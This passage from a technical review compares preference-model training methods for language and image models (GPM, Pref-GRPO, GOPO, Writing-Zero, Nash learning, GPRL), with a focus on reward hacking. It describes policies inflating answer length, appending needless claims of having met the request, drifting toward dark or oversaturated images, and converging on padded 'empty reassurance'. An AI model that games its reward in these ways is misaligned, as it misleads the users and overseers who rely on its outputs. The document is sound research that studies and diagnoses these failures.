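| Method and size of preference model | Preference model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
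|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 23.07 | 23.34 | 1,959 |
| SPPO, 2 billion | Bradley-Terry | 40.01 | 42.12 | 2,136 |
| SPPO, 2 billion | GPM | 36.06 | 45.61 | 2,498 |
| GPO, 2 billion | Bradley-Terry | 42.21 | 44.20 | 2,151 |
| GPO, 2 billion | GPM | 37.74 | 48.25 | 2,582 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | Bradley-Terry | 42.55 | 40.92 | 1,948 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | GPM | 39.45 | 41.64 | 2,385 |
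| GPO, 8 billion | Bradley-Terry | 40.37 | 38.56 | 1,969 |
| GPO, 8 billion | GPM | 38.98 | 41.54 | 3,249 |

All the trained policies improved greatly on the original model, even after the length correction. Zhang and colleagues report that the GPM consistently outperformed Bradley-Terry on win rate. This is true of the raw win rate, which was higher for the GPM in all 12 comparisons across all rounds.

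Policies trained on the GPM also produced longer answers in all 12 comparisons. After the length correction, they were ahead in only two, both from the first round. By the third round they were behind in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The richer preference model didn't stop answers from getting longer here, and the claim that it trained better policies holds only without the length correction.

The policy trained with GPO on the 8-billion-parameter GPM is the most worrying case. Between the second and third rounds, its average response length jumped from 2,115 to 3,249, while its length-controlled win rate fell from 40.81 to 38.98. Its raw win rate also fell, from 42.80 to 41.54, even though the judge favours long answers. The Bradley-Terry policy's two win rates fell by about 1.5 points each in that round, but its response length hardly changed. Over-optimisation may therefore have affected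 both policies, but made responses much longer only for the GPM policy. Confirming reward hacking would also require knowing whether each preference model's own score kept rising, which AlpacaEval doesn't measure.

### Other judges and benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini judge the policies. In all four third-round comparisons, the GPM again had the higher raw win rate but the lower length-controlled rate. With GPO and the 2-billion models, for example, it scored 74.78 raw and 64.52 length-controlled, against 71.68 and 71.75 for Bradley-Terry. With GPO and the 8-billion models, the length-controlled rates were almost equal, at 62.51 and 62.63. The paper lists the same length-controlled rate for the original model, 23.07, under both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo, although the raw rates differ. That figure was probably carried over by mistake, so comparing the trained policies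 with one another is safer than comparing them with the original.

MT-Bench has 80 conversations of two turns each, and GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10 without comparing it with another. These were the average grades after the third round, with the original model at 8.03:

| Method and size of preference model | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | 8.05 | 8.12 |
| GPO, 2 billion | 8.25 | 8.12 |
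| SPPO, 8 billion | 8.17 | 8.12 |
| GPO, 8 billion | 8.26 | 7.54 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much with so few questions. The exception is the policy whose answers had grown to 3,249 characters, which scored half a point below its starting model. It had scored 8.13 one round earlier, so its decline shows up on two benchmarks with different questions and grading methods.

### Were the longer answers worse?

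For the other GPM policies, the evidence is less clear. Some of the added length may have been useful detail, which a length correction would partly discount. The correction is also imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved the length-controlled win rate of a single policy, trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct, between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. That range is wider than any third-round gap between the GPM and Bradley-Terry with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, though not wider than the largest gaps with GPT-4o mini. The baseline answers in AlpacaEval average 2,049 characters according to Dubois and colleagues, so the correction has to extrapolate furthest for the policy that averaged 3,249.

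Policies trained on the GPM may also simply have moved further in each round. GPO's targets grow with the size of the scores, and the two kinds of preference model may produce scores of different sizes. Policies compared after the same number of rounds could therefore have had very different amounts of optimisation. One rough check is to match policies by raw win rate instead. With GPO and the 2-billion-parameter models, the GPM policy reached a raw win rate of 42.96 after two rounds, and the Bradley-Terry policy reached 44.20 after three. The Bradley-Terry policy's answers were still about 190 characters shorter, and its length-controlled win rate was 5.4 points higher, so faster movement alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

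Zhang and colleagues also tried dividing each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens in the loss. After one round with the 2-billion-parameter GPM, the average response length was 2,112, compared with 2,102 under ordinary GPO. The length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4o mini, was about ten points lower. One round is limited evidence, but it suggests that the preference for length came from the GPM and that this simple change to the loss doesn't remove it.

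Not all general preference models increase length this much. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SPPO and PairRM, its answers grew by only 167 characters over three rounds, from 1,899 to 2,066, and its final length-controlled win rate was 38.77. SPPO with Zhang and colleagues' GPMs added 426 characters with the 8-billion-parameter GPM and 539 with the 2-billion-parameter one, and the length-controlled win rates were 39.45 and 36.06. PairRM can also represent intransitive preferences, so the growth in length probably depends more on what a particular preference model learned from its data than on whether it can represent such preferences, though the two papers' training runs may differ in other ways.

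## Does comparing responses instead of scoring them reduce reward hacking?

GRPO needs one number per response, and a judge can supply it through comparisons alone, without a GPM's embeddings. The most direct way is to have the judge compare every pair of responses in the group. The reward is then the within-group win rate, the share of comparisons that a response wins against the others:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}\big[y_i \succ y_j\big]$$

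The bracketed term is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so a response that beats two of the three it is compared with gets 2/3. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed this reward for text-to-image models and argued that it makes reward hacking much less likely. People can often see reward hacking in an image at a glance, which makes images convenient for checking whether it has occurred.

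### The trouble with small differences

Wang and colleagues first trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on scalar reward models. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the colors became more and more saturated, and image quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images grew unnaturally dark.

Wang and colleagues blame reward hacking on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Reward models often give almost the same score to similar images. Suppose four images score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05. Their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, the same as for the earlier rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Training therefore pushes as hard on a gap of 0.05 as on a gap of 5. If the 0.05 arises because the reward model scores dark images slightly higher, training still pushes the policy strongly toward dark images. They call this an "illusory advantage".

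Their derivation slightly overstates the problem. They conclude that updates grow as the group's standard deviation σ shrinks, because the gradient contains the factor 1/σ. But the differences from the mean shrink in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. In any group whose rewards aren't all equal, the squared advantages average exactly 1. Near-ties therefore cause updates of normal size, and the harm is that a meaningless difference counts as much as a real one.

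### Do win rates solve it?

A judge that always picks a winner will rank the two groups the same way, with win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Standardising these gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 for both groups, so trivial differences between responses produce advantages as large as substantial differences do.

Win rates do limit the advantage an outlier can earn. The top image's advantage falls from 1.60 to 1.34, and the effect is stronger in larger groups. In a group of eight, one extreme scalar reward can earn an advantage of up to 2.65, while the winner of a consistent ranking gets 1.53. A policy that finds a feature the reward model greatly overrates will therefore learn it more slowly.

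Win rates are more spread out than scores, which Wang and colleagues count as a benefit, but the spread comes from treating every narrow win as a complete one. A judge that chose at random between near-identical images wouldn't help, because their win rates would cluster around 1/2 and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would stretch them out again. For small differences to count for less, the judge would have to report the probability of each win, and the update would have to leave out the division. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the top image in the first group would win 51% of its comparisons on average, and the top image in the second group 98%. Subtracting 1/2 gives 0.01 and 0.48, which reflect the real difference between the groups.

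Comparing responses also doesn't remove a judge's bias. If a judge prefers the darker of two otherwise equal images, the darkest image in the group gets a win rate of 1, even after the whole group has become darker. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random, the policy's score on their main benchmark fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This suggests that the method tolerates some random errors, but reward hacking exploits systematic ones.

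### Was it the comparing or the judge?

Pref-GRPO changed the judge as well as the reward, because its comparisons came from UnifiedReward-Think and the scalar rewards came from other models. To separate the effects of these changes, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's scalar scores into win rates, counting each image as beating every image with a lower score, and trained another policy on them.

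The table gives results on UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether images meet the specific requirements of 600 prompts, and on GenEval, another test of how well images match their prompts. ImageReward scores image quality, and none of the training runs used it.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 |
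| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 |

Most of Pref-GRPO's improvement in quality over training on UnifiedReward scores came from its better judge. Pref-GRPO leads by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, of which 0.70 came from converting UnifiedReward scores into win rates and 5.14 from the new judge. On GenEval, the conversion accounts for 0.85 of the 3.25-point lead.

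The conversion may still reduce reward hacking. Wang and colleagues report that it greatly reduced the drift toward dark images on its own, and they conclude that relative rewards are the main stabilising factor. If they are right, the improvement probably comes from the cap on outliers, since the conversion adds no new information about the images.

The evidence that comparing responses reduces reward hacking comes from inspecting sample images. Five people took part in the study, but they only checked Gemini's verdicts on 400 benchmark items, where Gemini agreed with the human majority 83% of the time. The automatic measures give mixed support. With HPSv2 as the reward, the policy's reward rose while its UniGenBench score fell below the starting model's, which is the usual sign of hacking. With UnifiedReward, both benchmark scores improved. ImageReward and two other independent scorers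 rated both visibly hacked models above the original, so their scores did not reflect the damage.

### GOPO keeps only the ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, apply a similar idea to text without any pairwise judge. A reward model learns from comparisons, they argue, so its ordering of responses is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps. GOPO (group ordinal policy optimisation) scores each response once, sorts the group and spaces the advantages evenly from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst:

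$$\hat A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

Here ρ_i is the response's rank, where 1 is the best. Both of the earlier groups of four would get −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2. A group of eight needs eight scores and no comparisons.

GOPO is nearly the same method as Wang and colleagues' converted scores. When there are no ties, win rates computed from scalar scores are evenly spaced too, so the methods differ only in step size. In a group of eight, GOPO's advantages are 1.31 times as large. But the two papers justify the method in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues want to stop GRPO from magnifying small gaps, while Choi and colleagues say GOPO is meant to magnify them, because the order is reliable even when the gap is tiny. Who is right depends on whether the reward model can rank close responses correctly. If it can, a full-sized advantage helps, but otherwise the policy learns noise or bias.

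Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, and had GPT-5 compare GOPO's responses with GRPO's after the same number of training steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of the comparisons on summarisation and 46% to 59% on chat. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

None of this tests for reward hacking. GPT-5 is a suitable gold judge, but it only compared the two policies with each other at each checkpoint, so both could have been getting worse. A faster rise in reward isn't evidence against hacking either. GOPO's larger advantages moved its policy away from the reference model faster, as measured by KL divergence, so at a given step its policy had been optimised more than GRPO's.

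### Writing-Zero and its reasoning judge

The most direct measurements of hacking in text come from Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, who trained models for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. They had noticed that policies trained on scalar rewards often ended a piece with a long explanation of how well it met the user's request, even when it didn't. Their replacement judge writes out its reasoning:

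1. It reads the prompt and two responses, and writes down principles for judging this particular pair.
2. It writes a critique of both responses based on those principles.
3. It gives each response a score from 0 to 10. Training uses only which score is higher.

Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimisation (BRPO) avoids comparing every pair of responses. It picks one response from the group at random as a temporary reference, and the judge compares the others with it. For a group of 16, this takes about 16 comparisons instead of 120. A response gets an advantage of 1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise. BRPO doesn't subtract the group's mean or divide by the standard deviation.

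Comparing against a single reference makes the signal noisier. If the reference is the best response in the group, every other response loses, including the good ones. Ignoring ties, a response's average advantage over all possible references is 2w_i − 1, which rises with its win rate, w_i. BRPO also discards a prompt when the verdicts are too one-sided, meaning 13 or more agree in a group of 16.

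Jia and colleagues trained two policies from the same 32-billion-parameter base model, one with a scalar reward and GRPO, and the other, Writing-Zero, with the pairwise judge and BRPO.

| Measure | Before training | Scalar reward with GRPO | Writing-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | – | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of needless explanation | – | 417 | 58 |
| Held-out reward model | 1.23 | 2.83 | 3.84 |
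| WritingBench | 6.89 | 8.87 | 8.29 |

Writing-Zero's responses were about a third shorter and had one-seventh as much padding. The gold judge, a held-out reward model that neither policy optimized, clearly favored Writing-Zero. Jia and colleagues trained this judge on human preferences for their own set of 211 test prompts, and they report that it agreed well with people's ratings.

By contrast, results on WritingBench, a public benchmark with a model as judge, favored scalar rewards. The policy trained on them got the highest score in the comparison, even though it had started producing gibberish early in training.

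Human evaluators compared a different pair of policies, Writing-R1 and a counterpart trained on scalar rewards. Jia and colleagues trained Writing-R1 with the same judge and optimiser, but started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Evaluators rated Writing-R1 better in 28 of 166 cases, worse in 18 and about the same in 120. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the human evidence is weak. The pairwise method may have a large advantage only when scalar training goes badly wrong.

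The experiment also can't show that comparing responses was what helped, because the judge and the optimiser changed together. No run combined the reasoning judge with GRPO or the scalar reward with BRPO. The experiment does rule out higher judge accuracy as the explanation. On a test set of creative writing, the pairwise judge agreed with people on 57.5% of pairs and the scalar reward model on 64.7%, yet the pairwise judge produced the better policy. One possible reason is that a judge that writes new principles for each pair makes less predictable mistakes, which would be harder to exploit, but Jia and colleagues didn't test this.

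### Why add a length penalty?

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar judge for fiction and short greetings. The judge writes criteria for the prompt and then picks the better of two responses. The policy generates six responses per prompt, and the judge compares each with another chosen at random from the group, so a group needs six comparisons. A response gets 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. GRPO then standardises the total reward, which also includes two penalties.

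The reward subtracts up to 5 points if a short piece runs too long or a long piece stops too early, and another 5 if the policy writes an outline for a short piece or omits one for a long piece. Winning is worth only 4 points more than losing, so the maximum length penalty outweighs the judge's verdict. Wei and colleagues say they added the length penalty because policies tended to become wordy on short pieces and to write too little on long ones. They also say that pairwise comparison reduces hacking through length, but their use of a penalty suggests that comparison alone isn't enough.

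A method for role-playing and similar tasks has the same feature. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits each group into pairs and judges every pair in both orders to cancel position bias. Among the winners, the shortest response gets the largest reward.

UniCreative does not use a gold judge, people or inspection to measure reward hacking, and it has no baseline trained on scalar rewards. Its 8-billion-parameter model improved from 77.11 to 82.42 on WritingBench, but that benchmark gave its top score to gibberish in Jia and colleagues' study. The share of greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%, but the training judge had learned from preferences in the same greetings dataset.

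### The cost of comparing

Pref-GRPO needs 28 comparisons for each group of eight. Wang and colleagues found this manageable for images. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of 16.

Comparing every pair of responses is harder with long texts. *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains agents on open-ended tasks, uses the full set of comparisons as the reference ranking but describes this as too slow for training with large groups. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response only with the best, median and worst so far, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to group size. Win rates then become misleading, because a response that happened to meet strong opponents looks worse than it is. UniCreative has the same problem because it draws opponents at random. *Reasoning Arena* corrects for differences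 in opponent strength by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results, which turns the comparisons back into a scalar reward for each response.

### One judge used both ways

Two studies come closer to isolating the effect of comparing, because each uses the same judge model to score responses and to compare them. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, using groups of eight responses and a 72-billion-parameter judge. The table shows overall scores on Deep Research Bench, where the untrained model scored 32.13. An epoch is one pass through the training prompts.

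| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| One score per response, Dr. GRPO | 35.95 | 37.38 |
| A score for each criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs, GRPO | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Three knockout tournaments, GRPO | 52.28 | 47.81 |

GRPO lost its entire gain in the second epoch when it used single scores, but kept improving when it used win rates. Comparing responses seems to have prevented over-optimisation, though it was not the only way to avoid the decline. GDPO also scores each response on its own, and it did as well as win rates by normalising the score for each criterion separately before adding them up.

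Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, started lower but didn't decline. This fits Wang and colleagues' diagnosis well, but Dr. GRPO also sums the loss over tokens differently, so the division may not fully explain the result.

These differences are somewhat uncertain because each result comes from a single run. Across Yang and colleagues' ten tournament designs, scores after one epoch ranged from 41.17 to 52.28, with no clear pattern. The 72-billion-parameter model also did the final grading, so there was no gold judge. Scoring took 8 judge calls per group, the three tournaments took 21, and the full comparison took 28. Training took 89 hours with the full comparison and 11 with scoring.

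In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared more methods on general prompts. They trained Qwen3-8B with groups of eight responses per prompt and again used one model as the judge in both training and testing.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on scores | 63.85 | 33.08 | 60.16 | 61.98 |
| Dr. GRPO on scores | 66.70 | 28.71 | 58.71 | 57.37 |
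| GOPO | 62.57 | 31.53 | 59.50 | 60.53 |
| Win rates from comparisons (RRC-SCR) | 83.60 | 39.98 | 60.59 | 63.00 |

GOPO, which keeps only the order of the scores, did slightly worse than GRPO on all four benchmarks. Having the judge compare two responses at a time did help, but it required 28 calls per group instead of 8. Similarly, in the Pref-GRPO ablation, converting scores gave a small gain, and using a judge that compares responses gave a much larger one.

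The gains are uneven, however. Training on win rates added almost 20 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 7 on Arena-Hard, where the judge compares each response with a baseline model's. It added only 1 point on WritingBench, where the judge grades each response by itself. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with an older 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 31 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 2 on WritingBench. Comparisons may reveal differences that individual grades miss, but the policy may also have learned to win this particular judge's comparisons without writing much better.

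## What is the policy optimising when it competes with its own samples?

The group's average reward can't rise during training, because the average pairwise scores in a group sum to zero. Suppose A beats B by 2 and C by 3, and B beats C by 1. Averaged over its two opponents, A scores 2.5, B scores −0.5 and C scores −2, which add up to zero. If training later improves all three responses equally, their scores don't change. Within-group win rates behave the same way, except that they average ½.

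GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so its advantages sum to zero under any reward. With a scalar reward, developers can still plot the mean and watch it rise. With pairwise scores, the mean stays flat whether the responses are improving, getting worse or exploiting the preference model. Umer and colleagues prove that GPRL's advantages sum to zero in every preference dimension, which they value because a zero baseline makes the updates less noisy. But because the mean stays flat, developers can't see the usual sign of reward hacking, a rising reward alongside a falling outside measure. To look for hacking, they have to score each new policy against fixed opponents, such as saved responses from the starting model, or compare it with the previous policy, as in the IPO run described earlier.

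### Why the target keeps moving

A scalar reward gives a particular response the same number throughout training. A response's average pairwise score also depends on its opponents, which come from the policy itself:

$$s(y\succ\pi\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[s(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

Training makes a response more likely if this score is positive. But as the policy changes, so do its opponents, and a response that used to win may start to lose. This is self-play in a zero-sum game, where two players each choose a policy and one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the language model plays both sides.

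Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what GRPO does when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. Let own(y) be the reward that response y can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total reward that the other responses can expect when y is in their group. For groups of size G, and without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's expected update is proportional to

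$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(\mathrm{own}(y)-\frac{1}{G-1}\,\mathrm{ext}(y)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The last factor is the change in the model's parameters that makes y more likely. The minus sign appears because GRPO compares each response with the group's mean, so a response that raises the other responses' rewards also raises its own baseline. To increase the group's average reward, the update would have to add ext(y) instead of subtracting it.

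Pairwise scores are a simple case.

1. A response's own expected reward is s(y ≻ π), its average score against the policy.
2. Each groupmate's reward averages G − 1 comparisons, one of them against y. Because swapping the responses reverses the sign, that comparison contributes −s(y ≻ π)/(G − 1) on average. Over all G − 1 groupmates, ext(y) is −s(y ≻ π), plus a constant that doesn't affect the update.
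3. The bracket in the formula therefore becomes

$$s(y\succ\pi)+\frac{1}{G-1}\,s(y\succ\pi)=\frac{G}{G-1}\,s(y\succ\pi)$$

GRPO thus follows the ordinary self-play update multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size. The factor is 2 for groups of two and 8/7 for groups of eight. It matters only if the reward also contains a term that isn't pairwise, such as a length penalty. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the pairwise scores, because their mean is already zero, but it shrinks the length penalty's contribution, so the pairwise scores count for G/(G − 1) times as much relative to it.

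Gao, Shi and colleagues also proved that this update need not be the gradient of any objective. If every update increased a fixed objective, the policy could never return to its starting point. Self-play on cyclic preferences can return there, so no single quantity can be increasing throughout. The exception is the Bradley-Terry model, under which self-play increases the average scalar reward even though the curve of pairwise scores stays flat.

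### Does competition reduce diversity?

Gao, Shi and colleagues tested rewards for diversity by training a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions as a random adult from a given country would, so that its answers should match the spread of opinion there. Part of the reward penalised a response for repeating the answer of another sample in its group. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time. Its squared error against the real distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49, whereas a corrected update that adds ext(y) reduced it to 0.08.

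A diversity bonus is symmetric, so if one response differs from another, both earn the bonus. GRPO credits the first response for being different, then penalises it for raising the second response's reward. The credit and the penalty cancel in groups of two, while in groups of eight GRPO keeps 3/7 of the weight the bonus should have.

With preference scores, one response's gain is its opponent's loss, so the credit and the penalty reinforce each other. Gao, Shi and colleagues therefore describe the win rates in Pref-GRPO as "harmless alone". Their finding of lost diversity thus isn't evidence against training on a general preference model, though it would apply to a diversity bonus that a developer added. Self-play can still narrow the range of responses, because if one response beats all the others, the policy does best by always giving it.

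### What happens in a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1, and the policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their expected scores are:

- A: 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1
- B: 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3
- C: 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

Training makes A and C more likely and B less likely. But A beats only B, which is becoming rare, and loses only to C, which is becoming common. A's score soon turns negative, and C becomes the most common. B then recovers because it beats C, and A recovers after B.

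The table shows this process when each update multiplies each response's probability by e raised to its expected score, then rescales the three probabilities to sum to 1. GPO's loss is designed to produce this update when its scaling constant is 1.

| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 14 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

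After 14 updates the policy has gone once round the cycle and favours A more strongly than it did at the start. The preference model would give each of these policies an average score of zero against itself. The final policy would therefore depend mostly on when the developer stopped training. On a benchmark that happened to favour one of the responses, the policy would appear to improve and then decline.

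### The Nash equilibrium

The natural target for self-play is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the cycle, this policy gives each response with probability ⅓, so every response has an expected score of zero against it.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed this equilibrium as the goal of preference training. They consider three groups of people whose pooled preferences form a cycle. When the groups are equal in size, the equilibrium gives all three responses equally often, and if one group grows slightly, the probabilities shift slightly. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward instead switches from always giving one response to always giving another. They argue that the equilibrium better reflects people who disagree. The equilibrium also exists without a cycle, and if the preference model rates one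 response above all the others, the equilibrium is to give only that response.

Zhang and colleagues proved that GPO approaches an equilibrium, but only for the average of all the policies from training, which answers each prompt by choosing one of those policies at random. The amount by which a challenger could beat this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. In the cycle above, the first 14 policies average to 0.29 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.31 for C. The best challenger beats this average policy by 0.09, whereas always answering C would beat the last policy in the table by 0.60.

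GPO's guarantee doesn't cover the last policy, which developers normally deploy because storing and running every earlier version of a large language model is expensive. The theorem also assumes that the policy can minimise the loss exactly in every round, and it provides little information about the three rounds used in the experiments.

### How a KL penalty can stop the cycling

A KL penalty with coefficient β lowers each player's payoff when its policy diverges from the reference policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this helps because it makes the payoff strictly curved in each player's policy, so the game has exactly one equilibrium.

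If we add such a penalty to the cycle example, with β = 0.5 and the starting policy as the reference, the policy stops cycling and settles at probabilities of about 0.45 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.31 for C. This is some distance from the original equilibrium, and always answering C would still beat the policy by 0.21 if the penalty didn't count. A weaker penalty would bring the policy closer to that equilibrium, but training would need smaller updates to stay stable.

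Munos and colleagues proved that the last policy converges under an algorithm called Nash-MD. In each update, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference policy, which pulls it back towards the reference. After T updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most

$$\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}$$

With β = 0.1, this bound falls below 1 after about 800 updates. With β = 0.01, the coefficient that Umer and colleagues use in their differently scaled objective, it takes about 80,000. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the theorem guarantees little at typical settings. It also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, which isn't true of a neural network. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends last-policy guarantees to parameterised policies for an online version of IPO.

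Ordinary self-play with a KL penalty can also converge, but Munos and colleagues note that the known guarantee depends on the smallest probability the reference gives to any response, which is close to zero for a language model. On a summarisation task with PaLM 2 as the judge, Nash-MD with a weight of one eighth on the reference beat pure self-play 59% of the time. Pure self-play beat a policy trained only against the starting model 79% of the time. The experiments were small and the methods were not tuned individually, but the results suggest that an opponent partly anchored to the reference works better than either a fixed opponent or pure self-play.

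Convergence may not require a penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) gives a method that doesn't use one, but does not reproduce the result on a language model, for lack of resources.

### What GRPO changes

These results don't carry over directly to GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation, which can change the equilibrium. Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 1. With these scores, the equilibrium policy produces A and B with probability 0.2 each and C with probability 0.6. In a group of two, however, dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into an advantage of 1 and every loss into −1. The three wins then count equally, so the equilibrium policy produces each response with probability ⅓. For larger groups, Gao, Shi and colleagues found no exact formula for the effect of the division, so they calculated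 it numerically.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO with groups of two is linked to Nash learning even when the rewards are scalars. Normalising the rewards within each pair keeps only the sign of their difference, so the policy maximises its probability of beating a sample from the previous policy. Apart from constants, this is the preference part of the Nash learning objective. With larger groups, the size of the reward gaps also matters, and in the large-group limit the policy maximises its expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the previous policy's rewards.

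They also found that GRPO's penalty differs from the one in the convergence proofs, which use KL(π ‖ π_ref). GRPO estimates the KL divergence from samples of the previous policy, and once training settles, the gradient of this estimate equals the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The difference could matter for reward hacking, because the main reason for having a penalty is to discourage responses that the reference would almost never write. Suppose the policy gives one response 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. If the reference would give that response one time in a million, the divergence in the proofs is about 13.6. At one time in a trillion, it is about 27.3. The reverse divergence is about 4.6 in both cases, so it penalises the policy almost no more for the much rarer response.

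### An equilibrium of the wrong preferences

Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could avoid reward hacking. One of their arguments is that a scalar reward model depends on which policy wrote the responses in its training data, whereas a perfect preference model only has to predict which of two responses people prefer, so it should stay valid as the policy changes. They acknowledge that a preference model trained on limited data is also less accurate on kinds of responses that are rare in that data. Self-play gives the policy a strong incentive to produce such responses.

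Suppose a policy chooses among three good responses that form a balanced cycle and a fourth, D, which is padded with empty reassurance. People like D least, but the preference model wrongly scores it 1 point above each of the others. If the policy starts by giving D 1% of the time, the update from the cycle example raises this to 60% after five updates and 99.6% after ten, while the average reward stays at zero. Always giving D is the only Nash equilibrium, so a method that converges faster would reach D sooner.

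A KL penalty can limit the damage. In this example, a coefficient of 0.5 would hold D at about 7%, but 0.1 would still let it reach 99.6%. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves a related result for methods that train directly on preference data. Even when the data cover good responses well, a single misleading example of a poor one can make many of these methods choose badly, although they penalise moving away from the initial policy.

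Lee and colleagues bound the harm such errors can do, assuming that the learner can compute the exact equilibrium of its learned preferences. They ask how far a rival could beat that equilibrium under people's true preferences, with the penalty included. For KL and similar penalties, this margin is at most proportional to the square of the preference model's error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. Without a penalty, halving a small error only halves the bound. RewardBench doesn't measure the relevant error, which is the error on responses that the trained policy writes.

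## How does General Preference Reinforcement Learning work?

GPO adds a GPM's preference dimensions together before the policy learns from them. General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), the method of Umer and colleagues, first scores each response in each dimension and puts the dimensions on a common scale, then combines them into an advantage for a GRPO-style update. A separate monitor tracks how the differences between responses are spread over the dimensions, and a controller changes the training settings if that spread shifts too far.

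### From eight responses to one update

The GPM is trained beforehand and stays frozen. Umer and colleagues used one with k = 3 preference dimensions. For each prompt x, GPRL does the following.

1. The current policy writes G responses. The main experiments used G = 8.
2. The GPM reads each response separately and produces its embedding, which is one point (a, b) in each of the k planes.
3. For each dimension l, GPRL fills a G-by-G matrix with the pairwise scores in that dimension alone, s_l(y_i, y_j | x).

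4. It averages each row, leaving out the response's comparison with itself:

$$\hat s_l^{(i)}=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s_l(y_i,y_j\mid x)$$

5. It normalises these averages within each dimension, using that dimension's own mean μ_l and standard deviation σ_l over the group:

$$\hat A_l^{(i)}=\frac{\hat s_l^{(i)}-\mu_l}{\sigma_l}$$

If σ_l is zero, every response gets 0 in that dimension.

6. It adds up the dimensions with weights λ_l(x), which gives the advantage:

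$$\hat A^{(i)}=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l(x)\,\hat A_l^{(i)}$$

7. The policy takes GRPO's clipped step with this advantage and a KL penalty.

Only the division by σ_l has an effect in step 5. Subtracting the mean changes nothing because the row averages already sum to zero. With k = 1 and a weight of 1, GPRL is GRPO with the average pairwise score as the reward.

The clipping probably has little effect either, because Umer and colleagues use each group of responses for only one update. When that update begins, each token's probability is the same as when the policy generated the response. That leaves the learning rate and the KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves.

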